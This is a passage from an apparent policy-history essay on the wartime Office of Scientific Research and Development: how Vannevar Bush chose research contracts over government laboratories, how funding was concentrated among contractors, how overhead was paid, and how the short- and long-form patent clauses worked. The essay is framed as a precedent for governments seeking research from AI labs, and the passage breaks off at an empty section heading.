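# Wartime contract research under the Office of Scientific Research and Development, and what it implies for mobilizing AI labs

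## American research and the military before June 1940

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) was the civilian agency through which the United States bought much of its new military technology during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt created it in June 1941, and it closed in 1947. It absorbed the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), founded a year earlier. Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer, was the first head of both. He contracted research out to universities and companies, which used their own staff, rather than building up government laboratories. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, put the agency's spending at over $536 million, across more than 2,500 contracts, with a full-time paid staff that peaked at 850. The money paid for work on radar, penicillin, malaria drugs, the proximity fuze (a radio device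 that sets off a shell when it comes near its target) and the early research on the atomic bomb.

Gross and Sampat argue that the OSRD, which started the atomic work along with dozens of other programmes, is in some cases a better wartime model for present problems than the more commonly cited Manhattan Project, the Army programme that built the bomb. Governments now face Bush's choice again with AI labs, the private companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. A state that needs these companies' knowledge can build its own laboratory, pay the companies for research, or take control of them.

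### Four ways for a state to get research done

The options differ in who owns the buildings and equipment, who employs the researchers, and who decides what they do.

| Arrangement | Who owns the facility | Who employs the staff | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | The state | The state | State officials |
| Research contract | A university or firm | The university or firm | The state agrees the problem; the contractor chooses the method |
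| Government-owned, contractor-operated plant | The state | The contractor | The contractor from day to day, on a programme the state sets |
| State takeover | The state, or the old owner under state command | The state, or the firm under state orders | The state |

Under a research contract, the government pays an outside institution to investigate a stated problem and report what it finds. This differs from an ordinary purchase because nobody can specify a discovery in advance. The government pays for effort and judgement, and may get nothing usable.

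A different problem arises when a company has the skill to run a plant but no reason to risk its own capital on one that will be worthless when the war ends. It then makes sense for the government to own the plant and the company to operate it. In 1918 the chemical company DuPont built and ran a huge gunpowder works at Old Hickory, Tennessee, on those terms.

A government can take over an industry without owning it. When President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, the companies kept their property and received compensation, while a federal director general ran the trains. The government returned control to the companies in 1920.

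Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, the OSRD later paid for new laboratories that universities ran, where the government supplied much of the equipment and the university employed the physicists.

### Where the research capacity lay

In 1940 most American research took place outside the government. Estimates compiled at the end of the war put the country's total spending on scientific research that year at about $345 million. Industry spent $234 million, roughly two thirds of the total. Federal and state governments together spent $69 million, and colleges and universities $31 million. The figures are rough and partly extrapolated from samples, but the ranking of industry, government and universities is not in doubt.

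Before the war, universities and endowed research institutes spent 70 per cent of their research budgets on pure science, meaning work with no practical end in view. This was nearly $23 million of the roughly $40 million spent on pure science nationally. Industry put about 5 per cent of its research budget into pure science, and government about 15 per cent. An agency that wanted new weapons would therefore need the universities for people who understood nuclear physics or very short radio waves, and the companies for people who could turn a laboratory set into something a factory could make.

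University scientists worked with little equipment. A typical science department spent 15 or 20 cents on apparatus, materials and technical help for every dollar it paid its research staff. Most industrial laboratories in the same survey spent one to three dollars.

The armed services also had laboratories, including the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington and the Army's aircraft centre at Wright Field in Ohio. These laboratories were small, and the Army and Navy ran largely separate programmes. Neither service made a serious effort to use civilian specialists in fields such as electronics.

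According to Gross and Sampat, the federal government funded almost no outside research except in agriculture. The National Institute of Health, for instance, had a small budget and spent most of it in its own laboratories. In agriculture, Congress had helped since 1887 to pay for experiment stations attached to the state agricultural colleges, reasoning that farms were too small and scattered to pay for research themselves. Earlier proposals for large-scale support had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy, while the government had to account to taxpayers for their money.

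How much the war increased federal research spending is less certain. Gross and Sampat put the OSRD's total spending at 10 to 100 times what the whole federal government had been investing in research. The wartime estimates suggest a smaller increase, since the OSRD's $536 million was about eight times the government's research spending for 1940 and was spent over some five years.

### What an outside institution would want settled

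A university or company that takes on government research has to ask who pays for the building where the work is done and who owns the results.

Direct costs are the expenses of a particular project, such as salaries, materials, apparatus and travel. Indirect costs, or overhead, are the expenses of keeping the institution open, such as heating, the library, bookkeepers and wear on the buildings. No one can say exactly how much of the overhead a given project uses. Suppose a physics project needs $10,000 in salaries and equipment, and its fair share of the overhead is $3,000. If the sponsor pays only the $10,000, the university has to cover the other $3,000, and its losses grow with every further project. At peacetime scale, a university might absorb the loss as part of its mission. A. N. Richards, the pharmacologist who chaired the OSRD's medical committee, later told a Senate subcommittee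 that none of the universities doing the agency's work could have afforded it from their own resources on the scale the emergency required.

Patents raise a harder problem, because both sides want the same thing. A patent lets whoever holds title to it stop everyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a term of years. The holder can also sell the patent, leave it unused or license others to use the invention. A licence gives permission to use the invention but no power to keep others out. It can be free or carry a royalty, and it can cover every use or only some, such as military ones.

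When a radio company develops a new vacuum tube with public money, either the government or the company can hold title to the invention. If the government holds title, it can license the tube to the company's competitors and, in principle, refuse it to the company whose engineers invented it. If the company holds title and the government has a free licence for military purposes, the Army pays no royalties on its tubes, but the company can charge civilian users for an invention that taxpayers financed. A firm that has spent twenty years and its own money on tubes will say that the government's contract paid only for the last step. That is sometimes true, and it is hard to write a general rule that identifies those cases. The NDRC faced this dispute almost as soon as it began offering contracts.

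### Scientists in uniform, 1917–1918

The United States had tried to mobilise its scientists once before. In 1916 the National Academy of Sciences, a private honorary society with a charter to advise the government, set up the National Research Council to enlist researchers in national defence. The council had little money of its own and no authority over the services. It also assumed that the Army and Navy would identify what they needed and ask for help, so it depended on officers knowing enough recent science to ask the right questions.

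Much of the work moved into the military. The physicist Robert Millikan, one of the council's leaders, took a commission in the Army's Signal Corps and directed research as an officer. In 1918 the Army's new Chemical Warfare Service absorbed the civilian programme on poison gas, and many of its chemists entered military service. Of the four arrangements, this was the government laboratory in its strictest form, with researchers under military orders. It solved the funding problem, since the services had appropriations and the council did not, but it let superior officers choose which problems to study.

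During the First World War, Bush worked as a civilian with the National Research Council and built a device to detect submarines by the disturbance they cause in the Earth's magnetic field. It worked on wooden ships but failed on steel ones, such as destroyers. The experience left him with a low opinion of how the military and civilian scientists worked together, and relations between the council and the services never fully recovered.

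Much of the story of 1917 as a failure comes from men who later ran the OSRD and had reason to contrast it with what came before. Gross and Sampat warn that participants' accounts of the OSRD may reflect their own policy aims. But the council's lack of funds and authority is documented, and Bush set out to avoid both weaknesses.

### The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics

A second precedent, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), was still operating in 1940, and Bush was running it. NACA, the forerunner of NASA, was created in 1915 by a rider to a naval appropriation bill, with a budget of $5,000. Franklin Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, attached the rider, according to Defense Media Network's *From NACA to NASA*. By 1939, the committee had about 500 employees and a budget of a little over $4 million a year (NASA 1995).

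A board of part-time members headed the NACA. According to the NACA's own record, those at its October 1939 meeting included the Army and Navy air chiefs, the heads of the Bureau of Standards and the Smithsonian Institution, and private citizens such as Orville Wright and Charles Lindbergh. In a 1946 letter quoted in NASA's *Model Research*, Bush wrote that, as he understood it, the board was meant to combine officials who sat by virtue of their posts with individuals who represented science and the public in general. He was objecting that the aircraft industry had gained half of the outside seats. He believed that an industrialist could be impartial, but he thought that Congress and the public would not believe it.

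Historians commonly treat the NACA as Bush's model for the NDRC. Gross and Sampat cite Daniel Kevles to that effect, and *Model Research*, Alex Roland's history of the NACA (NASA, 2024; first published 1985), states it outright. The two had similar boards but carried out research differently, because the NACA had spent twenty years moving away from contracts.

In its early days the NACA paid universities for particular investigations. As its own laboratory at Langley Field, Virginia, grew during the 1920s, the universities' share of the work shrank. In 1935, after a federal commission urged closer ties with universities, the NACA asked Congress for $25,000 to spend on university research in the following fiscal year, enough to nearly double its total spending on such research since its founding. Roland found the committee's reasons for spending so little on universities in the margins of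 a brief by Alexander Klemin, who headed the aeronautics school at New York University. Klemin argued that original research needs independent minds in many places, and that universities did it far more cheaply than government agencies. Joseph Ames, then the NACA's chairman and himself a university president, wrote "not true" beside the claim about cost. The committee's staff believed that one well-equipped central laboratory did better work than scattered professors could. The NACA advertised its laboratories as conducting research "under unified control, for all agencies".

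Millikan tested this position in the late 1930s. He now led the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), whose wind tunnel could not meet the demand from southern California's aircraft makers, and he asked the Army Air Corps to pay for another. The NACA saw the proposed tunnel as a potential rival. It was seeking a second laboratory of its own at Sunnyvale, California, and expected Congress to complain of duplication if universities built tunnels with federal money. The Army declined Millikan's request and built a tunnel at Wright Field instead, and a congressman's bill to fund the Caltech tunnel failed. This happened shortly before Bush proposed a system of federal contracts with universities.

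The NACA's experience also gives some idea of how fast a state can build laboratories. Congress approved the Sunnyvale project in August 1939, and research quickly got under way there, in October 1940. The engine laboratory at Cleveland, which Congress approved in 1940, went less well. More than a year later, none of its buildings was complete. Research started in June 1942, and the laboratory cost more than twice the original estimate, according to NASA's history. The committee had neglected engines for two decades, so it had to borrow people from industry who knew how to plan an engine laboratory.

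An existing government laboratory, by contrast, turns readily to military work. A plan that Roosevelt approved in June 1939 would have put the NACA under a joint Army and Navy board in an emergency. It also exempted the committee's staff from military service case by case, so that they would not end up in uniform as scientists had in 1917. The services never had to use their new power, because the committee voluntarily gave their requests priority. By the eve of Pearl Harbor, 71 per cent of its work was on specific military projects, and it had largely put aside fundamental research.

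### Bush and his colleagues

Before joining the NACA in 1938, Bush had been vice president and dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had helped found the company that became Raytheon, so he knew both universities and business from the inside. According to Carnegie Science, he moved to Washington in January 1939 as president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research foundation headquartered a few blocks from the White House. He became chairman of the NACA that October.

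Three men shaped the plan with Bush. Karl Compton, a physicist, was president of MIT and had been Bush's superior there. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, had been an officer in the Chemical Warfare Service in 1918. Frank Jewett led both the National Academy of Sciences and Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. The four had served together on a National Research Council committee since 1937 and used its meetings to discuss the war they expected. All were Republicans wary of a larger federal government, but they had concluded that the military's own laboratories would not produce the weapons such a war would demand. In June 1940, Bush took a one-page proposal for a new committee to Roosevelt.

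## Why Bush chose contracts over government laboratories, 1940–1941

Bush met Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, while German armies were advancing through France, and won his approval for the National Defense Research Committee in less than fifteen minutes. At its first meeting, on 2 July, the committee decided to contract its research out to universities and companies, although it could legally have done the research itself.

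### From the proposal to the first meeting

Bush had contracts in mind before he saw the president. In May he had asked John Victory, the NACA's secretary, to draft an Act of Congress creating the new body. According to *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968), the draft allowed the body to contract with universities, companies and individuals for studies and reports. James Phinney Baxter, the OSRD's official historian, finished the book in 1946.

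Roosevelt set up the committee by executive action instead of waiting for a new law. He placed it under the Council of National Defense, an inactive group of cabinet secretaries dating from 1916. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* (Owens 1994) explains that this quickly gave the committee the power to sign contracts and easy access to presidential funds. Bush later agreed with critics who called the move an end run around established channels.

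Bush recruited his colleagues by telephone. Conant asked only whether the committee was real and whether Bush would head it. Compton and Jewett joined, as did Richard Tolman, a Caltech physicist who had come to Washington that month to offer his services. The other members were the Commissioner of Patents, Conway Coe, and one officer each from the Army and Navy.

Bush also visited the heads of the two services. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, expected urgent purchasing problems to swamp his laboratories and thought he would have more research money than they could use. He was pleased that a civilian body might take over some of the work, and he offered to transfer funds to it. On 17 June the head of the Army's air forces took Bush to Wright Field to look for projects that universities could do under contract. By 20 June, a week before the committee legally existed, the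 Army had given him three lists of research it wanted.

The order of 27 June allowed the committee to conduct research, use the National Bureau of Standards and other government laboratories, or contract with outside institutions. Conant later recalled that he had expected the government to build laboratories and staff them with scientists in uniform, as in 1918, until Bush told him that the committee would write contracts instead. The vote on 2 July therefore seems to have confirmed a choice Bush had already made.

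At that meeting the committee had no staff beyond its eight members. It split into five divisions: armour and ordnance; bombs, fuels, gases and chemistry; communications and transport; detection and instruments; and patents. It also took over a small government committee on uranium. No member had a ready model for a research contract. Irvin Stewart, a former communications regulator whom Bush had hired as executive secretary, asked the Civil Service Commissioner for advice, who referred him to Oscar Cox, a senior Treasury lawyer whose department was already advising other defence agencies. Owens considers Cox's help essential to the agency's success as a contractor.

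### What the OSRD added in 1941

The NDRC signed more than 200 contracts in its first year, but its remit covered only research. It was supposed to show that a device could work and then hand it to the Army or Navy, which would develop and manufacture it. That left nobody clearly responsible for the engineering needed to turn a laboratory model into a weapon that a factory could produce. The committee had no authority over military medicine, although in most earlier American wars disease had killed more servicemen than battle had. It also had no formal way to coordinate its work with research in the services and the NACA.

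*Executive Order 8807* (Roosevelt, 1941) established the Office of Scientific Research and Development within the Executive Office of the President on 28 June 1941. Bush became its director and reported only to the president. Congress funded the OSRD, whereas the NDRC had relied on the president's discretionary funds. The OSRD could develop weapons as well as investigate them. Bush wanted that power partly because a military service that had rejected an idea on paper would find a working model harder to ignore.

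The NDRC continued as a branch of the OSRD, with Conant as chairman, but it lost its independence. Kline and Dexter (2016), in *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, note that it could now only advise and assist the director. It recommended contracts, and Bush decided whether to approve them. A new Committee on Medical Research, under A. N. Richards, did the same for medicine. Bush had been reluctant to take on medical research, which he thought prone to feuds, and agreed only once he was sure Roosevelt would support him against other agencies. An Advisory Council brought together the heads of these committees, the chairman of the NACA and representatives of the Army and Navy.

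The order, which Baxter reprints with a 1943 amendment, also made the OSRD the centre for mobilising the nation's scientists. But neither this order nor the June 1940 order let Bush compel a university, a company or a scientist to work for him, so he could only make agreements with them and pay them.

### How a project won approval

An idea for a weapons project could come from the armed services, an Allied government or the agency's own scientists. A section, which was a small group of specialists within an NDRC division, turned the idea into a proposal with a plan of work, a list of possible contractors, and estimates of cost and duration. The full committee voted on proposals at weekly meetings and forwarded them to Bush for a final decision. He could also authorise urgent requests immediately. Gross and Sampat found that a review could take less than a week.

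Bush later wrote that most of the worthwhile programmes began in the sections, where civilian specialists met officers who knew the problem in the field. The sections therefore had considerable power over science, while Stewart's office handled the legal and financial business and eventually employed about a third of the agency's full-time staff. In 1942 Jewett complained that Bush had delegated too much to division heads who lacked experienced administrators. Bush answered that the work depended on the judgement of the people closest to it. That December the NDRC replaced its five divisions with eighteen narrower ones, two panels, and special sections for atomic fission and the proximity fuze.

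Weapons sections usually chose a problem and then looked for a laboratory to work on it, but in medical research, laboratories sent in their own proposals. More than thirty committees of the National Research Council reviewed these in consultation with Army and Navy medical officers and gave each one a letter grade. The Committee on Medical Research usually followed the grades, and Bush gave the final approval. If nobody proposed a study that the committee needed, its members approached a suitable researcher themselves.

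### Finding the contractors

The NDRC spent its first summer surveying universities to find those laboratories. Jewett wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities to ask about their staff and facilities. Conant then wrote to fifty institutions with large research programmes, asking them to list only the fields in which they were exceptionally qualified. By early August Bush's assistant, Carroll Wilson, had compiled the replies into a report that the staff called "the Bible". After Pearl Harbor the agency made a similar survey of industry, mainly to find companies that could take a device from laboratory trials towards mass production.

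The divisions looked for the institution that could do good work soonest. They preferred one that needed few new people, buildings or instruments, and gave less weight to cost or to spreading money around the country. They often chose a university because a recognised expert already worked there. For example, the chemistry division gave the University of Nebraska a contract for work on arsenic compounds used in chemical warfare because a faculty member there had done the most important recent American research on them.

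General ability could count for more than experience. In October 1940 the division told a meeting of chemists that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure oxygen in aviators' breathing equipment. Linus Pauling of Caltech spent several days looking for a physical property that distinguished oxygen from other common gases. He chose its response to a magnetic field and designed an instrument based on it, which Caltech developed under contract. Werner Bachmann, a chemist at the University of Michigan, had never worked on explosives and was dismayed when the NDRC asked him to. Within a year, according to Baxter, he had developed a manufacturing process that saved the government more than $100 million.

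Industry did about two thirds of the country's research in 1940, but the NDRC turned mainly to universities. Its members expected the government to order weapons from American companies in unprecedented quantities, and they chose not to ask too much of the companies' scientists early on.

### Where the money went

Bush's first estimates were small. At a breakfast in June 1940 he suggested that the committee might spend $5 million in its first year, and some of those present thought the figure very high. In July he asked the Bureau of the Budget for $10 million and received $6.5 million. Gross and Sampat give budgets of $6.2 million for the fiscal year 1940–41, $39.6 million for 1941–42 and $142.5 million for 1942–43. Their total through 1945–46 is $536 million, of which nearly $350 million was for the last three years.

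Owens found that the estimate for 1941–42 rose from $11 million in April 1941 to almost $26 million in August, before the United States entered the war. Baxter writes that money was never a limiting factor, though he also describes a shortage in July 1941, when Congress was late passing its annual appropriations. MIT's trustees promised to cover up to half a million dollars in salaries for key staff at its radar laboratory, and Compton persuaded John D. Rockefeller Jr. to guarantee another half million. The government's money arrived soon afterwards.

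A few contractors received most of the funds. The table uses the contract obligations Gross and Sampat compiled from the agency's records. An obligation is the amount the government commits to pay under a contract.

| Contractor | Obligations ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | 106.8 | 23.1% |
| Caltech | 76.6 | 16.6% |
| Harvard | 29.1 | 6.3% |
| Columbia | 27.1 | 5.9% |
| Western Electric, the largest industrial contractor | 15.2 | 3.3% |
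| Ten largest university contractors together | 284.0 | 61.5% |
| Ten largest industrial contractors together | 57.8 | 12.5% |

Radar accounted for 94 per cent of MIT's money, and rockets and guided missiles for 95 per cent of Caltech's. The three universities that received the most were those of Compton, Tolman and Conant, and Western Electric was the manufacturing arm of AT&T, whose laboratories Jewett ran. These institutions were also among the strongest in the country, so the ranking alone does not prove favouritism. The concentration of funding later drew criticism in Congress. Massachusetts, California and New York together received almost three quarters of the money for weapons research.

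The medical committee received far less than the NDRC. Gross and Sampat describe its budget as one tenth of the NDRC's, but their figures by state imply a ratio closer to one to twenty, with about $21 million in medical contracts and about $440 million in NDRC contracts.

The published contract totals do not quite match. Gross and Sampat count more than 2,500, including 1,500 from the NDRC, 570 from the medical committee and about 100 for atomic fission. Other accounts give 2,200. Those three groups add up to about 2,170, so the lower total probably covers only them, while the higher one includes about 330 contracts outside them.

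The dollar totals also differ. If MIT's $106.8 million was 23.1 per cent of all obligations, the total was about $462 million, or $74 million less than the agency's reported spending. Some of the difference may be money spent outside contracts, since the OSRD also paid for its own administration and could transfer funds to government laboratories. Contracts missing from the smaller total could also explain some of it. Obligations are 14 per cent below spending, and the lower count of contracts is 13 per cent below the higher one. These similar gaps may point to missing contracts, but Gross and Sampat do not reconcile either pair of figures.

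### Competing explanations for the choice

Much of the testimony about why Bush chose contracts comes from people who ran the agency, and the historian Daniel Kevles warned in 1977 that they had policy aims of their own. Bush and Conant both read all of Baxter's manuscript before publication. The committee's writings and actions from 1940 are therefore better evidence than its members' later accounts, and they most strongly support the explanation that Bush chose contracts to put good scientists to work quickly.

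On 29 August 1940, less than two months after its first meeting, the committee approved chemistry contracts with nineteen institutions. The institutions agreed to start work before anyone had drawn up the contracts, and research was under way across the country by the start of the September term. The NACA's new engine laboratory at Cleveland, by contrast, did not begin research until 1942. Contracts also gave the committee access to scientists whom the government had trouble hiring, because it offered worse pay and less freedom than universities and industry. By October 1941, 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists had taken part in OSRD research, according to figures from Stewart that Gross and Sampat cite.

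But speed does not explain the whole system. The original plan was to leave scientists in their own laboratories, and the chemistry division tried for many months to keep to it. But chemists with different skills needed to work side by side, so the division eventually set up large groups at several universities. Radar and rockets needed central laboratories from the outset. These were large new facilities that the OSRD paid for and universities ran. At Harvard's laboratory for jamming enemy radar, the director came from Stanford, and more of the 600 staff came from Californian institutions than from Harvard. The government was paying to create a laboratory and move people to it, much as it would have done for a laboratory of its own, but it still had a university employ them.

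Scientists' desire for autonomy helps to explain why Bush chose contracts. Many remembered how the services had directed research in 1918, and Baxter reports that most liked working at their home institutions. University presidents liked it too, because they wanted to keep their staff together. But if freedom had been the main aim, Bush could have offered grants, which let researchers choose their own problems and follow up whatever they found. Owens notes that Public Health Service officials, who fought Bush for control of medical research, preferred grants for that reason. Bush's contracts protected scientists from military command but kept the choice of weapons problems with his committee. In a 1968 foreword to Baxter's book, he called independence from military control the essential element of the OSRD. He was then arguing that the country had lost that relationship between scientists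 and the military during the Vietnam War, which is the kind of policy aim Kevles had in mind.

Japan's Army and Navy gave small grants to individual scientists instead of contracting with universities for larger programmes, and most academic scientists stayed outside the war effort. Germany largely confined war research to military and industrial laboratories until 1942. Baxter partly blames these arrangements for both countries' weak results. The comparison supports Bush's decision, but he could not have known any of this in July 1940, so it does little to explain his motives.

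Documents from June 1940 show that Bush was anxious not to threaten the armed services. His proposal promised to supplement their research, not replace it, and he repeated this in his first meetings with the service secretaries. Because he bought research from universities, he did not have to compete for military laboratories or take command of their staff. He also interpreted his powers narrowly in other ways, turning away general research on steelmaking and synthetic rubber and supporting a separate government council to assess inventors' ideas. Despite this caution, the Naval Research Laboratory regarded the NDRC as a competitor, and Bush had to seek support from other Navy offices. Contracts were also not necessary for good relations with the services, since the NACA had its own laboratories and worked closely with both the Army and the Navy.

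Companies' bargaining power mattered mainly after Bush had chosen contracts. Several firms refused to sign the NDRC's first contracts because of the patent terms, and the committee had to offer them better ones. These refusals cannot explain why Bush wanted contracts, because the NDRC was already offering them. But the firms' knowledge gave them a broader advantage. Only they had the engineers and factories to turn many inventions into products, and in 1940 Bush had no means of forcing them to cooperate.

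Owens puts more weight on Bush's politics. He describes the OSRD as an example of "associationalism", a 1920s approach to government in which officials coordinated private organisations and left the work to them. The OSRD managed research centrally from Washington while private contractors carried it out. Owens compares it with the War Industries Board, which tried to coordinate American industry in the First World War. Both bodies relied on private elites and tried to protect their arrangements from politicians and bureaucrats. Unlike the board, which could do little more than advise, the OSRD could sign contracts and pay for work. In Owens's view, associationalism let Bush mobilise quickly but later undermined his hopes for civilian control of research.

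Bush's politics would explain why universities remained the employers even at laboratories the government had paid to create, but the direct evidence for his views comes from after the war. In letters that Owens quotes, Bush complained in 1947 about a New Deal philosophy of having a great bureaucracy control everything, and in 1954 about research run on the "bright ideas of bureaucrats". His conduct in 1940 fit these views less well. He still chaired the NACA, whose researchers were government employees and which was building two more government laboratories that summer.

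## What the research contract said about work, costs and patents

Since the NDRC could not compel anyone to work for it, its contract had to offer terms that universities and companies would accept. It also had to describe research whose outcome nobody knew. Gross and Sampat quote the historian A. Hunter Dupree, who called the contract one of the agency's great inventions. They draw much of their account of the contract's wording from Stewart's *Organizing Scientific Research for War* (1948), the agency's administrative history.

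### Starting before the signature

According to Stewart, nearly all contractors began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. The agency could send this letter once Bush had approved a project, to tell the institution that a contract would follow. Lawyers could then keep arguing about the terms without delaying the research, but the institution was meanwhile hiring people and buying equipment under an unfinished agreement.

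The agency's small size also helped. Baxter writes that Stewart let ordinary contracts move quickly and gave difficult ones special handling. Stewart or Bush was always available to make a decision that might have taken two weeks in a large department, where several offices had to agree.

Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, with an informal understanding that the agency would extend them if the work was going well. The agency could therefore stop paying for an unpromising line of research when a contract ended. Contractors took a risk because renewal was not guaranteed, and by then a university might have recruited physicists from across the country. Their exposure was evident in the July 1941 shortage, when MIT's trustees had to promise salaries themselves.

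### A problem and a report, but no method

Under the performance clause, the contractor agreed to carry out studies and experiments on a given problem and to send the committee a final report of its findings by a certain date. The clause stated the objective in general terms and did not prescribe a method. Stewart explained that the committee kept it flexible so as not to hamper the contractor in the details of the work.

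A contractor could therefore meet its obligations without inventing anything. If a chemist spent six months on a new way to make an explosive and reported that it did not work, the university had still done what it promised. The government took the risk of failure, which made it easier for an institution to accept a hard problem in an unfamiliar field, as Michigan did with Werner Bachmann's explosives work.

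Gross and Sampat quote another historian's description of these agreements as "part contract and part grant". Bush saw no conflict between the two, because he thought it was possible to agree on objectives with a researcher and still leave him free. But the freedom applied only to the method. Baxter stresses that the agency had hired the scientists "to hit an assigned target". One or both of the armed services also assigned at least one liaison officer to each project.

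Secrecy rules also limited researchers. Before anyone could start work, government investigators had to check them, and they had to take an oath and sign a statement that they had read the Espionage Act. They could then see only the classified information their duties required, so a chemist who could choose his experiments might still not know what a group elsewhere had learned about a related problem.

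Universities did very different things under these contracts. Some provided only space and management, but more often they also supplied some of the scientists. Others used their existing staff and buildings and added little. Caltech went beyond research and produced thousands of rocket motors. A clause written for investigations evidently allowed a good deal of manufacturing when the services needed equipment quickly.

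### Payment at cost

In December 1941, Bush described the OSRD's agreements as "cost-basis contracts". The agency repaid what the contractor spent on the project and added an allowance for indirect costs. Hayadan's *America in Test Tube*, a July 2026 account of an article by Gross and Sampat in the journal *Science*, describes the principle for universities and companies as "no profit, no loss".

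The allowance was 50 per cent of direct labour costs (the pay of the people working on the project) for universities and other non-profit institutions, and 100 per cent for companies. David Lloyd Kreeger, a government lawyer who had edited the Justice Department's report on federal patent policy, gives direct labour costs as the base in *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* (1947), and Hayadan's account agrees.

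Suppose a university and a company each take on a project that needs $6,000 in pay and $4,000 in materials, apparatus and travel.

| | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of project staff | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Materials, apparatus and travel | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Overhead allowance | $3,000 (50% of pay) | $6,000 (100% of pay) |
| Total payment | $13,000 | $16,000 |

If the university's real indirect costs are $3,000, it breaks even. But if the same $10,000 project needs only $3,000 in pay and $7,000 in equipment, the allowance falls to $1,500 and the university has to cover the other $1,500 itself. With $9,000 in pay and $1,000 in equipment, it receives $4,500, which is $1,500 more than its indirect costs. A flat percentage could produce "no profit, no loss" only on average, but it meant nobody had to work out how much of the library or the heating each project had used.

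The companies' overhead rate was twice the universities', but the gap was smaller as a share of direct costs, because the OSRD paid no overhead on equipment and industrial laboratories bought more of it. In the pre-war survey, universities spent up to 20 cents on apparatus, materials and technical help for each dollar of researchers' pay. At 20 cents, overhead would add about 42 per cent to a department's direct costs. It would add 50 per cent for an industrial laboratory that spent one dollar on those things per dollar of pay, and 25 per cent for one that spent three. The comparison is rough, because the survey counted technicians' wages with the apparatus, while the OSRD presumably treated them as labour. That would raise the allowance, especially for companies.

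Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, call the allowances generous and explain that the agency wanted to make it worthwhile for institutions to lend their best people. But the Army and Navy offered companies more. According to Kreeger, they usually paid research contractors their costs, overhead and a reasonable profit, and let them keep the commercial patent rights. A company that worked for the OSRD without a profit had more reason to care who would own its inventions.

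### The first patent clause and the companies' refusal

Most companies already required their researchers to sign over any inventions, so the dispute was between the company and the government. Kreeger thought that if a contract did not mention patents, the courts would probably treat the contractor like an employee, and the government would own whatever the contractor invented under a contract that called for invention. A company therefore needed an explicit clause to keep its inventions.

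The NDRC's first patent clause gave the company no such assurance. It let the committee alone decide whether to seek a patent on an invention made under the contract and who would own it. The principle was that the public should own what it had paid for. But the clause left contractors dependent on the government's judgement, as Stewart admitted, and several companies refused to sign.

Stewart set out the companies' case at length, and Gross and Sampat reproduce it. The NDRC was asking leading companies to take their best people off their own projects and put them, at cost, on problems the committee had chosen. Those people brought know-how that the companies had spent years and often large sums acquiring. Much of the work was close to what the companies already did, so a government contract might only bring forward an invention they would have made later, and sometimes it paid for only a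 small change to an existing one. Yet a company could lose the right to use the result in its own business, while the government licensed it to competitors.

Long negotiations produced a second clause, which became known as the "long form" for its lengthy terms. The original became the "short form". Under the long form, the contractor had the first right to patent its inventions, and the government received a free, irrevocable licence to make and use them for military, naval and national defence purposes. The contractor had to report every invention before the final settlement of the contract. If it chose not to patent an invention, the government could do so, and the contractor then received a free, non-exclusive licence.

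The committee also wanted a free licence for every government use, but the companies refused. A civilian agency therefore had no free right to an invention that federal money had paid for. It could still use the invention, because a 1910 law, amended in 1918, prevented a patent owner from stopping the government or its contractors. But the owner could sue the government for compensation in the Court of Claims. The lack of a free licence for civilian agencies mattered little during the war, when most demand was military, but it preserved the companies' chance of selling to those agencies afterwards.

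### One invention under both clauses

Suppose a radio company takes an NDRC contract to improve aircraft receivers, and one of its engineers designs a vacuum tube that survives hard vibration. The tube depends on a special glass seal that the company patented in 1935 with its own money. Makers of car radios will want the tube when the war ends.

Under the short form, the company reports the tube and waits for the committee to decide who owns the patent. If the committee takes ownership for the government, the company needs a licence to sell its own tube for car radios, and its rivals may get one instead. The committee could also let the company own the patent, but the company would not know the decision when it assigned its engineers to the project.

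Under the long form, the company itself applies for the patent. The Army and Navy still pay no royalties on the tube, but the company can charge car radio manufacturers for a licence or leave the tube unused. The military licence does not cover airport radios, so the Civil Aeronautics Administration may also have to pay if it wants to use the tube in them.

The government's free licence for military use covers the tube but not the company's older seal, and another factory cannot lawfully make the tube for the Army without rights to both. Kreeger reports that the OSRD's long-form contracts therefore included an option to buy "reproduction rights", or permission to use the contractor's other patents where the new article required them.

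### Which programmes used which clause

The NDRC kept the short form for programmes in which the government supplied much of the equipment, personnel and training. These included radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech and submarine detection at Columbia. The companies' argument about years of private investment had little force at a laboratory that the OSRD had paid to create.

Medical contracts also used the short form, since medicine had strong norms against patenting, especially for publicly funded research. The medical committee made exceptions when it needed a particular company, including in unfunded contracts with drug firms. Atomic fission research contracts began under the long form, but the agency switched them to the short form once a bomb looked possible. Gross and Sampat say these choices caused little controversy at the time.

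Nearly all the industrial contracts used the long form, as did about half of those with academic institutions. Kreeger's figures show that the short form covered only about a third of the OSRD's contracts but two thirds of its spending, or more than $325 million. Most contractors thus had first claim to their inventions, while most of the money went to research whose inventions the government could control. Judging the policy requires both facts, though critics and defenders could each cite only the one that suited them.

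The armed services left patents with their contractors far more often than the OSRD did. The War Department awarded about 11,500 research contracts in the fiscal years 1940 to 1945, and only 37 gave the government full ownership of patents. The Navy signed about 2,350 during the war, apparently without asking for ownership in any. The OSRD's willingness to leave patents with companies was therefore ordinary for the time, and the large share of its research that it kept under public control was more unusual.

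Gross and Sampat count nearly 8,000 inventions and 3,000 patents from OSRD research. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred Wave of Innovation* (2023), a think tank's summary of another of their papers, gives 7,900 inventions and more than 3,100 patents. Both counts work out to about two patents for every five inventions. The same research also produced about 2,500 scientific articles and more than 10,000 technical reports, so patent counts leave out much of what the agency bought.

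### The objection that the public paid for private patents

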